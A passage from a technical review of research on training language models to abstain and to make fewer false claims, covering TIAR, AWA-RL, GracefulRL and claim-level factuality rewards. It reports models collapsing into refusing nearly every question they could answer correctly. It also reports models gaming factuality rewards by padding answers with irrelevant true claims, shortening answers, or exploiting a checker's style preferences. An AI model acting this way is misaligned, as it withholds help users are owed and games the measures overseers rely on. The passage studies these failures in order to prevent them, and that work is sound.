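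*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but changes how strongly GRPO reinforces abstentions. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score GRPO gives each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. If one of four attempts is right, abstentions gain 0.5, and if three of four are right, they lose 0.5. The fixed rewards already favor abstaining when fewer than half of the attempts are right and answering when more than half are, and the adjustment strengthens this effect.

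Pan and colleagues make the adjustment after GRPO has compared the rewards. Changing the abstention reward itself would also change the group average and, on hard questions, weaken the reinforcement of rare right answers. When they tried changing the reward itself, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 CRAG questions and tested it on *AbstentionBench*. Their main measure was abstention F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declined and the share of its abstentions that were warranted. With TIAR, F1 was higher than with the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, just over half, and average accuracy was nearly unchanged at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results table it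 has or shares the best score in only two categories for Llama and three for Qwen3-8B. So TIAR hardly reduced accuracy, but it also showed little benefit. The clearest over-abstention in the paper comes from DPO, which reduced Llama's accuracy on one small dataset to 69.6%, while the other methods reached at least 87%.

### Search agents

A search agent may also need to decline when its searches don't find the evidence it needs. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia over several rounds to answer questions that require combining facts from several articles. In the main "cold-start" runs, the model first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a larger model and then went through reinforcement learning.

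Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), uses the scale with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question they estimate p, the success rate of a version trained without abstention, and start from an abstention reward of

1 − p^γ

They call γ the "courage" factor, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.10 on a question with p = 60% and about 0.45 on one with p = 5%. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, answering the first question earns 0.40 more than abstaining, and abstaining on the second earns 0.15 more than answering. The fitted reward widens these margins to 0.50 and 0.40, so the model gets a clearer signal in both cases. The threshold is about 25%. A second term lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than the estimates predict and raises it if the model abstains less often.

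The table shows the cold-start results per 1,000 questions, averaged over three test sets. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures, and precision is the average reported in the paper.

| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 | 55.9% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 | 64.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 469 | 193 | 338 | 70.8% |
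| Fixed, 0.6 | 438 | 141 | 421 | 75.0% |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 426 | 133 | 441 | 74.7% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 545 | 330 | 125 | 62.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 509 | 266 | 225 | 66.4% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 484 | 210 | 306 | 69.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 | 73.8% |

With the fixed reward of 0.2, the model lost 64 right answers and avoided 163 wrong ones. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it avoided almost as many wrong answers, 157, and lost only 23 right ones. Right answers made up 28% of the missing answers with the fixed reward, above its 20% threshold, and 13% with AWA-RL, below its threshold of about 25%.

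AWA-RL's advantage over the fixed reward shrinks as the model becomes more cautious. With γ = 1, AWA-RL gives 458 right answers and 159 wrong ones. Interpolating between the fixed-reward results gives about 449 right answers for the same number of wrong ones, and a difference that small could be chance. Most of the benefit is at mild levels of caution, where the model trained with the fixed reward declined to answer too often.

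The averages also hide large differences between the test sets.

| Test set | No abstention reward: right / wrong | Fixed, 0.2: right / wrong | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 674 / 323 | 657 / 222 | 684 / 219 |
| MuSiQue | 392 / 605 | 339 / 466 | 395 / 468 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 591 / 379 | 467 / 133 | 508 / 151 |

AWA-RL lost no right answers overall on HotpotQA or MuSiQue. The entire average loss came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it gave 83 fewer right answers and 228 fewer wrong ones. Right answers made up 27% of those missing answers, about twice the average share and slightly above the threshold.

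Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach abstention through the choice of training data. When refusals made up 10% of the searches that the model imitated, and no reinforcement learning followed, the model gave 525 right answers and 366 wrong ones, compared with 530 and 470 without refusals. Including refusals thus removed 104 wrong answers and lost only five right ones, but AWA-RL with γ = 0.125 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Mixing unanswerable questions into cold-start reinforcement learning had almost no effect. Even when they made up 30% of the data, the model declined only 1.8% of the test questions. Song and colleagues had much more success with 10% unanswerable questions, but they rewarded "I don't know" on mathematics problems that a model could recognize as flawed.

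Without the initial imitation stage, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 produced 195 fewer wrong answers and 34 fewer right ones, while even a small fixed reward made the model refuse nearly everything. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task, so γ = 0.2 may not suit other models. The method also needs an extra pass through the training questions to estimate p.

### Luck, knowledge or lost skill

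Of the answers that went missing, only 12% to 23% were right for TruthRL and 13% for AWA-RL, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from questions these models usually got wrong. A model that is right one time in five probably has partial knowledge, since a blind guess at an open question is almost never right, but it should still withhold such answers under the threshold.

These shares are also net figures. On HotpotQA, AWA-RL got more right answers than the run without an abstention reward, so it must have correctly answered some questions that the other run missed, while declining others. If there were many such gains, the share of declined questions that it could have answered is higher than the comparison suggests.

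A forced-answer test on the declined questions, like the one in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, would settle this, but none of the five studies includes one after training among its main results. Jha and colleagues made a similar comparison before training by giving the medical questions with and without the "I Don't Know" option. Removing the option raised both models' right answers by about 2 points and their wrong answers by about 5. Blind guessing among four options would produce a similar result, though the comparison rests on about seven declined questions per model.

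In one case, a model trained to abstain lost more accuracy than its abstentions can explain. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on mathematics problems, replacing the answers it had got wrong with "I don't know", and then trained it with three-way rewards. In the four runs where the model declined least, it declined 5% to 12% of the problems and got 25% to 32% right. Even if it had answered every declined problem correctly, its accuracy would have been 31% to 41%, below the 46% it scored before this training. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning had raised accuracy to 66%, so the loss probably came from the fine-tuning rather than the reward for abstaining.

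## Why abstention training can end in refusing everything, and how to prevent it

When Zhang and colleagues trained their search agent without the initial imitation stage, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made it refuse nearly every question. By Chow's rule, a model given that reward should decline only the questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. But the rule describes the behavior with the highest expected reward, and training changes a model in small steps that can lead to a different behavior. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen.

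### How the training signal fades

They treat abstention as a choice the model makes before answering. The model answers with probability a = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a number that training adjusts. If answering earns m on average and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward is a × m. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes with v, is

a(1 − a) × m

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no training signal to start again, even on questions where answering would bring more reward than abstaining.

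The KL penalty ought to help, because it charges the model for moving away from a reference model that answers most questions. Che and colleagues show that its gradient contains the same factor. If v₀ is the reference model's value of v, the full gradient is

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time, so v₀ is about 2, and the trained model now answers 0.01% of the time, so v is about −9.2. With β = 0.001, the penalty adds only 0.011 inside the brackets. By comparison, if a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, m is −3.1 for a question the model has a 25% chance of getting right. The penalty's pull back toward answering is therefore much weaker than the reward's push toward abstaining, and it fades as fast as the reward signal does.

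The usual KL penalty is averaged over the current model's responses. A model that almost always refuses writes hardly any answers, so their loss barely affects the average. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead would keep the model answering at a low rate, roughly proportional to the penalty coefficient β, but RLHF does not normally do this. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, also weakens as answers become rare.

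Meanwhile, the average reward improves. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80 of its 100 training questions and a 95% chance on the other 20. A wrong answer again loses 4.5 points, so the threshold for answering is about 82%.

| Behavior | Total expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −235.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Answers only the 20 easy questions | 14.5 |

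Refusing everything achieves 94% of the possible improvement. A developer watching the average reward rise toward zero would think training was going well, even as coverage fell to zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so each halving takes twice as long as the last.

### The conditions for collapse

The analysis applies only when answering every question loses reward on average, as in the table. Jha and colleagues' results on medical questions are consistent with this. Their Granite model began refusing most questions only when the threshold rose above its accuracy before training. Their Qwen model, whose accuracy was above every threshold they tried, never collapsed into refusing.

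The questions must also share one bounded readout, meaning that the same few parameters turn the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right into a decision to answer. Lowering the shared baseline to stop wrong answers to hard questions then lowers the answer rate on easy ones too. Because the readout is bounded, confidence can raise v by only a limited amount, which is not enough to keep the model answering easy questions once the baseline has fallen far. If every question had its own v, training would approach Chow's rule.

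Finally, the model must be able to abstain during training. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

The collapse need not be permanent, because training slowly gives the confidence signal more weight until the model starts answering the easy questions again. In simulations with the penalty set to 4.5, refusing everything remained the model's most likely choice for about 33,000 units of training time in one setting and for more than 10 million in two others.

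Many models could meet the condition about average reward. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The others would lose points overall if they answered every question, even with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, assuming that models mostly decline the questions they are least likely to get right.

But meeting this condition does not guarantee collapse. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with a two-way reward, most of its answers from memory were wrong, so answering everything would lose points overall at their penalty of 1. Yet with the three-way reward, the model still answered about half the questions. Che and colleagues suggest that curated or retrieval-based training data prevented collapse in such runs. That is plausible for the version with retrieved documents, which was right slightly more often than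 wrong, but less so for the version that answered from memory. However, these results are on test questions, and the training questions may have been easier.

### How GRPO can replace the penalty

GRPO can also change which questions the model learns to decline, because it divides by the spread (the standard deviation) of the group's rewards. Take a group of eight responses with one answer and seven refusals, where the answer earns r and the refusals earn 0. The average is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| × √7/8, so the normalized score of the answer is

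(r − r/8) ÷ (|r| × √7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65

A right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the designed penalty is 1 or 9. The effective penalty is therefore always 1, so a designed penalty of 4.5 produces a threshold of 50% instead of the intended 82%.

This replacement happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. At higher answer rates, normalization changes the speed of training but keeps the designed threshold. On a question with a 70% chance of a right answer, the designed penalty first lowers the answer rate, and the replacement raises it again once answers become rare. The rate settles near one answer per group, so it depends on the number of samples per group and hardly at all on the designed penalty. TruthRL already used a penalty of 1, so the replacement changes nothing there.

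Groups in which every response is a refusal give no training signal, because all the rewards are equal. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only refusals. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that discarding them doesn't help, because the expected movement per generated response stays the same.

### Collapse in language models

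The first test of the predictions about GRPO used a four-parameter readout trained on top of a frozen model. Below a certain answer rate, changing the designed penalty affected neither the direction nor the speed of training. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered this threshold by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

They then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, in three runs with different random seeds. The model had a 15% to 35% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer. They used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation,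 so that normalization cannot have caused the result.

In all three runs, the median answer probability on 500 easy held-out questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. This forced-answer test, which the abstention studies in the previous section lacked, shows that the model was abstaining on questions it could still answer correctly.

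In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty, the median answer probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the drop on the easy ones. At the end of training, the size of the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed models, compared with 108 in the control, and the collapsed models' KL gradient was almost 0 too.

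A run with Qwen2.5-7B started from a more cautious model, which, when offered the option to refuse, answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. The model also collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered some time between steps 6,310 and 7,943, reaching a median answer probability of 1.0 but a mean of only 0.65, so it still refused many easy questions. This run used one seed, so the recovery could happen at a very different time in another run.

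These tests are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a language model. They do not show how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers built the mixture of questions to produce a loss on average and restricted refusal to a single token, whereas an ordinary model refuses in free text, perhaps after pages of reasoning. The theory also does not cover standard transformers, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer.

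### An objective that keeps its pull toward success

The method GracefulRL, which Arora and colleagues introduce, keeps abstention as an action but changes what training maximizes. It divides outcomes into success, fallback and error, where the fallback is any safe alternative, such as "I don't know". With rewards of 1, c and 0, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes

P(success) + c × P(fallback)

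GracefulRL instead maximizes

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm matters because the gradient of log P(success) is the gradient of P(success) divided by P(success). When success becomes rare, the gradient of P(success) shrinks in proportion, and dividing by P(success) cancels this effect.

Suppose a model chooses among the three outcomes with a softmax, which turns three adjustable scores (logits) into probabilities, and has nearly collapsed, with P(fallback) = 0.99, P(success) = P(error) = 0.005, and c = 0.4. The ordinary objective is then 0.401, and its gradient on the success logit is 0.005 × (1 − 0.401), or about 0.003. Under the new objective, that gradient is about 0.6, because the success term contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.005) and the error term almost nothing.

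| Logit | Ordinary gradient | GracefulRL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.003 | 0.597 |
| Fallback | −0.001 | −0.592 |
| Error | −0.002 | −0.005 |

The push toward success is about 200 times as strong, and it comes almost entirely at the expense of the fallback.

GracefulRL is a special case of the method in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for rewards between 0 and 1. The method picks a reward level at random and maximizes the log-probability of exceeding it. With rewards of 0, c and 1, exceeding a level below c requires only that the model avoid an error, while exceeding a level above c requires success. The level falls below c with probability c and above it with probability 1 − c, which gives the formula above.

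Training can only estimate this objective from a limited number of responses. The successful responses to a question share a credit of 1 − c equally, and all the responses that avoid an error share a credit of c. A single success gets as much of the success credit as thirty would together, but if no response succeeds, there is no success to reinforce. In the example, 32 responses contain at least one success only 15% of the time, so the average gradient on the success logit is about 0.09 rather than 0.6. This is still about 30 times the ordinary gradient, but it also approaches zero as success becomes rarer. The proof that the gradient does not vanish applies to exact probabilities and assumes that some change to the weights can still make success more likely.

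The logarithms also change which behavior is best. Suppose every answer to a question has the same chance p of being right. If p is at least c, the model should always answer under both Chow's rule and the new objective. If p is below c, it should never answer under Chow's rule, but the new objective is highest when it answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), which is two-thirds when c = 0.4 and p = 0.1. The new objective therefore resists collapse partly by allowing more wrong answers than the original reward would.

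### GracefulRL in mazes and mathematics

Arora and colleagues first trained a small network to reach a goal in a maze or retreat to a safe square. With RLOO and a reward of 0.1 for retreating, the network stopped retreating. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still reached the goal some of the time, and at 0.3 or more it soon always retreated. This fits the condition about average reward, since collapse began when the reward for retreating exceeded what the network earned by trying. Entropy bonuses did not preserve success, as the analysis of the fading gradient predicts.

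GracefulRL made fewer errors than the other methods at the same success rate, but it could still collapse. With c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per maze ended with the model always retreating, while runs with 64 still succeeded some of the time.

For mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on about 17,000 competition problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once (c = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and a sentence after each problem indicated which level applied. At c = 0, the sentence instructed the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. At c = 0.8, it read "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A user can therefore adjust the model's caution by changing that sentence.

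On AIME problems, the 4B model's error rate fell from 79.1% with the most optimistic prompt to 8.9% with the most careful one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The paper describes this as a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, because c = 0 rewards only success, but both figures come from the same model under different prompts.

About 4% of the answers the model withheld were right, so it gave up few right answers to avoid many wrong ones. Still, given its error rate at c = 0, the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems with that prompt, and so at most 17.8% with the careful one. At most two-thirds of its answers with the careful prompt were therefore right, although at c = 0.8 it should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.8 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the model would average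 at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would get by refusing everything. The objective's tolerance for wrong answers may explain part of this, and AIME may also be harder than the training problems. Many users would still prefer a model that solves some problems, which suggests that a reward of 0.8 for abstaining overstates what a refusal is worth to them.

With ordinary RLOO and c = 0.4, the 1.7B model ended up declining every training problem. Tying the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate caused the opposite failure. The 4B model declined about 30% of the problems at first, but fewer than 0.5% after about 850 steps.

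The 4B model's average abstention F1 on *AbstentionBench*, which covers many subjects besides mathematics, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general-purpose model of the same size. This suggests some transfer beyond mathematics, but a model can get a high F1 by refusing often. About 45% of the test questions called for abstention, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions.

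### Minesweeper

A model can become more cautious without succeeding less often. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to play Minesweeper on a 36-cell board with six mines. Opening every safe cell counted as success, hitting a mine or making an invalid move as an error, and running out of turns as the fallback. The table gives results on 500 new puzzles. MaxRL maximizes log P(success), which is the same as GracefulRL with c = 0.

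| Method | c | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At c = 0.5 and 0.75, GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than MaxRL. The MaxRL model made errors more often late in the game, when it had little to lose from a risky move. The researchers suggest that learning to avoid mines leads the model to safer positions, from which it can finish more easily. The puzzles may also favor caution, because a player can solve all of them by logic alone. Each value of c had one training run, and success dipped slightly at 0.25, so some of the 10-point gain could be variation between runs.

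### Refusing during training or only afterward

Che and colleagues prevent collapse by removing the option to refuse during training. As with thresholded RLCR, the model answers every question with a confidence q, and software applies the threshold only after training. The reward is

α × correctness + 1 − (correctness − q)²

With α = 1, this is RLCR's reward plus a constant, which gives only a weak incentive to improve on hard problems. They recommend a larger α to strengthen that incentive. At confidence q, the reward for a right answer is α − 1 + 2q higher than for a wrong one, so at 10% confidence, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the difference from 0.2 to 1.2.

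They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way with α = 2, on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage on the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. A linear classifier read the model's confidence from its activations after the question; the model did not state it in words. At the start of training, the classifier passed fewer than half of the easy questions, so its quality limits the method.

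The only direct comparison between the two approaches favors GracefulRL. In Arora and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it had more successes and fewer errors than RLCR with a confidence threshold, at every level of caution and for both model sizes. But RLCR was a weak baseline. The smaller model gave only three confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from. The researchers tested the larger model at step 800, where it had the highest reward on a separate set of problems but was well past its peak accuracy on AIME. They also trained RLCR with α = 1 and without the logarithm that strengthens rare successes. GracefulRL's advantage may therefore come partly from better training of the answers.

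*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* supports this caution. It found that TruthRL made fewer errors than a confidence threshold applied to the same starting model when both answered the same share of questions, but it attributes this to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. It therefore recommends ordinary post-training for the task, then having the model abstain when its score from an existing confidence estimator falls below a threshold.

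For single questions, having the model report its confidence seems safer, because it cannot learn to refuse everything and the user can set any confidence threshold later. GracefulRL has a clearer advantage on tasks that take many steps. In Minesweeper, for example, the model has to decide before each move whether to take a risk, so a confidence score for the finished answer comes too late.

Neither method has been shown to work at frontier scale. The largest model in either study had 7 billion parameters, and all the language models came from the Qwen family. Che and colleagues tested only short factual questions, and Arora and colleagues did not test agentic coding or other long tasks. In such tasks, even choosing the fallback can be difficult. A model solving a mathematics problem can say that it doesn't know, but an agent halfway through changing a database may have to restore the earlier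 version or hand the work to someone else.

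## Fewer false claims in long answers

A choice between answering and declining is too coarse for long answers, so HALT removes only the parts a model gets wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied existing abstention methods to Qwen3-8B, and its average score for long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2 on a scale that counts both accuracy and amount of information. The methods below instead score complete answers by their claims and train the model toward higher scores.

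### Counting claims

FActScore, the measure behind most of the early work, uses a language model to split an answer into claims that each state one fact, and checks every claim against Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later measure, keeps only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Human checkers are slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites about nine minutes to check one biography and about $2,000 to check 505.

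Precision here is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and a model can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose a model's answer contains 20 claims, 14 of them true, for a precision of 70%. After training, it gives a shortened version with 8 claims, 7 of them true, which raises precision to 87.5% but halves the number of true claims.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 14 | 7 |
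| False claims | 6 | 1 |
| Precision | 70% | 87.5% |
| F1, if a full answer needs 7 true claims | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| F1, if a full answer needs 20 true claims | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The model dropped 12 claims, and 7 of those were true. Precision does not measure this loss, so VeriScore also calculates recall, the number of true claims divided by the number a full answer should contain (capped at 1), and combines the two into an F1 score. But nobody knows how many claims a full answer should contain. Researchers usually take the median number of claims in a set of answers, and the last two rows show that this choice can reverse the ranking. Reporting the numbers of true and false claims separately is safer.

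Even these counts don't measure whether the claims answer the question. A model could get perfect precision and a high count of claims by giving every user the same accurate encyclopedia article.

### Training on pairs of answers

Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, scored them, and used DPO to make the model favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair. One version scored answers with FActScore. The other, which needed no reference text, turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model, and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

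| Training | Biographies: true / false | Medical answers: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO with confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With FActScore, the model gave more true claims and fewer false ones, so it did not gain precision by giving less information. Human raters also found that the accuracy of a similar model based on Llama-1 rose from 58% to 85% on biographies. But GPT-4 judged about two-thirds of the Llama-2 answers less conversational than before. Tian and colleagues trained and tested on the same two kinds of question, so their results provide little evidence about the effect on a general assistant.

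Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested that effect with Llama-2-70B in *FLAME*. Their method changes both stages of training. In SFT, the model imitates its own earlier answers to factual instructions and human answers to all others, which avoids teaching it facts it doesn't know. A pilot study had shown this danger in a 7-billion-parameter model, which was less accurate after training on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents than after training on its own, even though the biographies written with retrieval were more accurate.

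In the DPO stage, FLAME uses two sets of preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for factuality. The model itself rates the answers for helpfulness. The factuality pairs cover only factual instructions, and their answers are ranked by the share of claims that retrieved documents support. Lin and colleagues discarded factuality pairs in which one answer was much more helpful than the other. In the table, the win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained for helpfulness alone.

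| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training for helpfulness made biographies 22% longer and added more than twice as many false claims as true ones. Training for factuality alone removed false claims but produced a less helpful model than helpfulness training did. FLAME looks like a Pareto improvement over helpfulness training, though its biographies still contained more false claims than true ones.

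### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

DPO usually learns from answers collected before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, so the checking has to be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running its checks in parallel. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with a version of GRPO. The reward is

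F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

where F is the number of true claims and T the total number of claims. The last term is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Because of the extra 1, the first term increases with the number of true claims even when precision stays the same. A single true claim scores 0.5 and nine true claims score 0.9, although precision is 100% in both cases. Still, the first term is 0.67 for the 20-claim answer in the earlier example and 0.78 for the 8-claim answer. If the judge prefers only the longer one and μ is 0.1, the scores become 0.77 and 0.78, so the shorter answer still scores higher. If λ is also set to 0.1, the scores become 1.04 and 0.99, and the longer answer scores higher.

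Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several weights. They averaged the results over six sets of factual questions and measured the win rate against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
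| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show why counting true claims is not enough. Both models improved on every factual measure, but the judge rated their answers lower because the models had filled them with accurate statements that were largely irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

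The relevance term corrected this with almost no loss of precision. The paper's main model uses λ = 0, so it gave more detail without a separate reward for detail. It made about half as many false claims as the original and 23% more true ones. SFT followed by DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

A win rate of 54.4% is reasonable evidence that the answers did not become less helpful, but it is a narrow test of capability. It covers the same six sets of factual questions, and the main results include no tests of mathematics or programming.

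### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance for each question, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if this checker finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. Both answers in the earlier example would get 0 if the checker noticed their errors. An answer can get 1 even if it leaves things out, says only "I don't know", or makes a false claim that the retrieved passages don't address.

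The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests, using GRPO with a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models with VeriScore as a graded reward. These are the results for the 8B model.

| Reward | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHalu | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
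| Graded (VeriScore) | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training reduced the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed about 16 false claims per biography. It also kept its knowledge. When it had to answer short factual questions, its accuracy went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Results in mathematics and programming were the same or slightly better.

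The 4B model's rate of false claims on biographies fell similarly, from 81.9% to 46.5%, and its average on the general tests slipped from 58.7 to 58.2. The graded reward lowered the 4B model's AlpacaEval score by 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the larger model.

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a training run if its score on any of the general tests fell by more than 10%, so this rule partly explains the absence of large losses. The reported version of the 8B model with the graded reward had already fallen by more than 10% on AlpacaEval.

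### Why all-or-nothing might work better

The explanation in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is that a graded score can slightly reward changes unrelated to accuracy, such as a different style, added safe generalities, or phrasing that the checker favors. An all-or-nothing score gives no partial credit for these changes.

GRPO can give these small gains a large effect on training. Because it divides by the spread of a group's rewards, two answers that score 0.70 and 0.72 get adjusted scores of −1 and +1, just as a completely false answer and a completely true one would. If both answers contain an error, the all-or-nothing reward gives both 0 and training favors neither. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread, which may be one reason their graded reward did less damage.

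But the all-or-nothing reward creates a strong incentive to make fewer claims, which a model can do without changing its style. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being free of errors, compared with 66% for 8 claims and 95% for one.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the model wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so the safe range may be narrow and may differ between models. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar tendency toward shorter answers in models that were also trained by checking claims.

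Three further experiments varied the reward, and they support the explanation only in part:

- One kept the same checker but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles, as the explanation predicts. However, the rating expressed how confident the checker was that the answer contained no error, which is different from partial credit for being mostly right.
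- Another converted VeriScore to 0 or 1 with a cutoff at 0.5, and the answers still got worse. So a two-valued reward is not enough by itself. But with this cutoff, an answer can get full reward with many false claims in it, so the experiment does not test an all-or-nothing rule.
- The last one rewarded the share of claims that the sources did not contradict. The model responded with true but less relevant statements.

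A more direct test would give a reward of 1 only if VeriScore found every claim true. That would show whether the benefit comes from the all-or-nothing rule or from judging the answer as a whole.

The graded baseline is also weaker than the method it represents. It used VeriScore as its reward without a relevance judge, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already shown that omitting the judge makes answers less helpful. The evidence supports the all-or-nothing reward over a graded score for accuracy alone, but not over one that also rewards relevance.

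### Results from other teams

Luo, Peng and colleagues trained four models with both kinds of reward. The scores are average F1 on five sets of questions, in percent.

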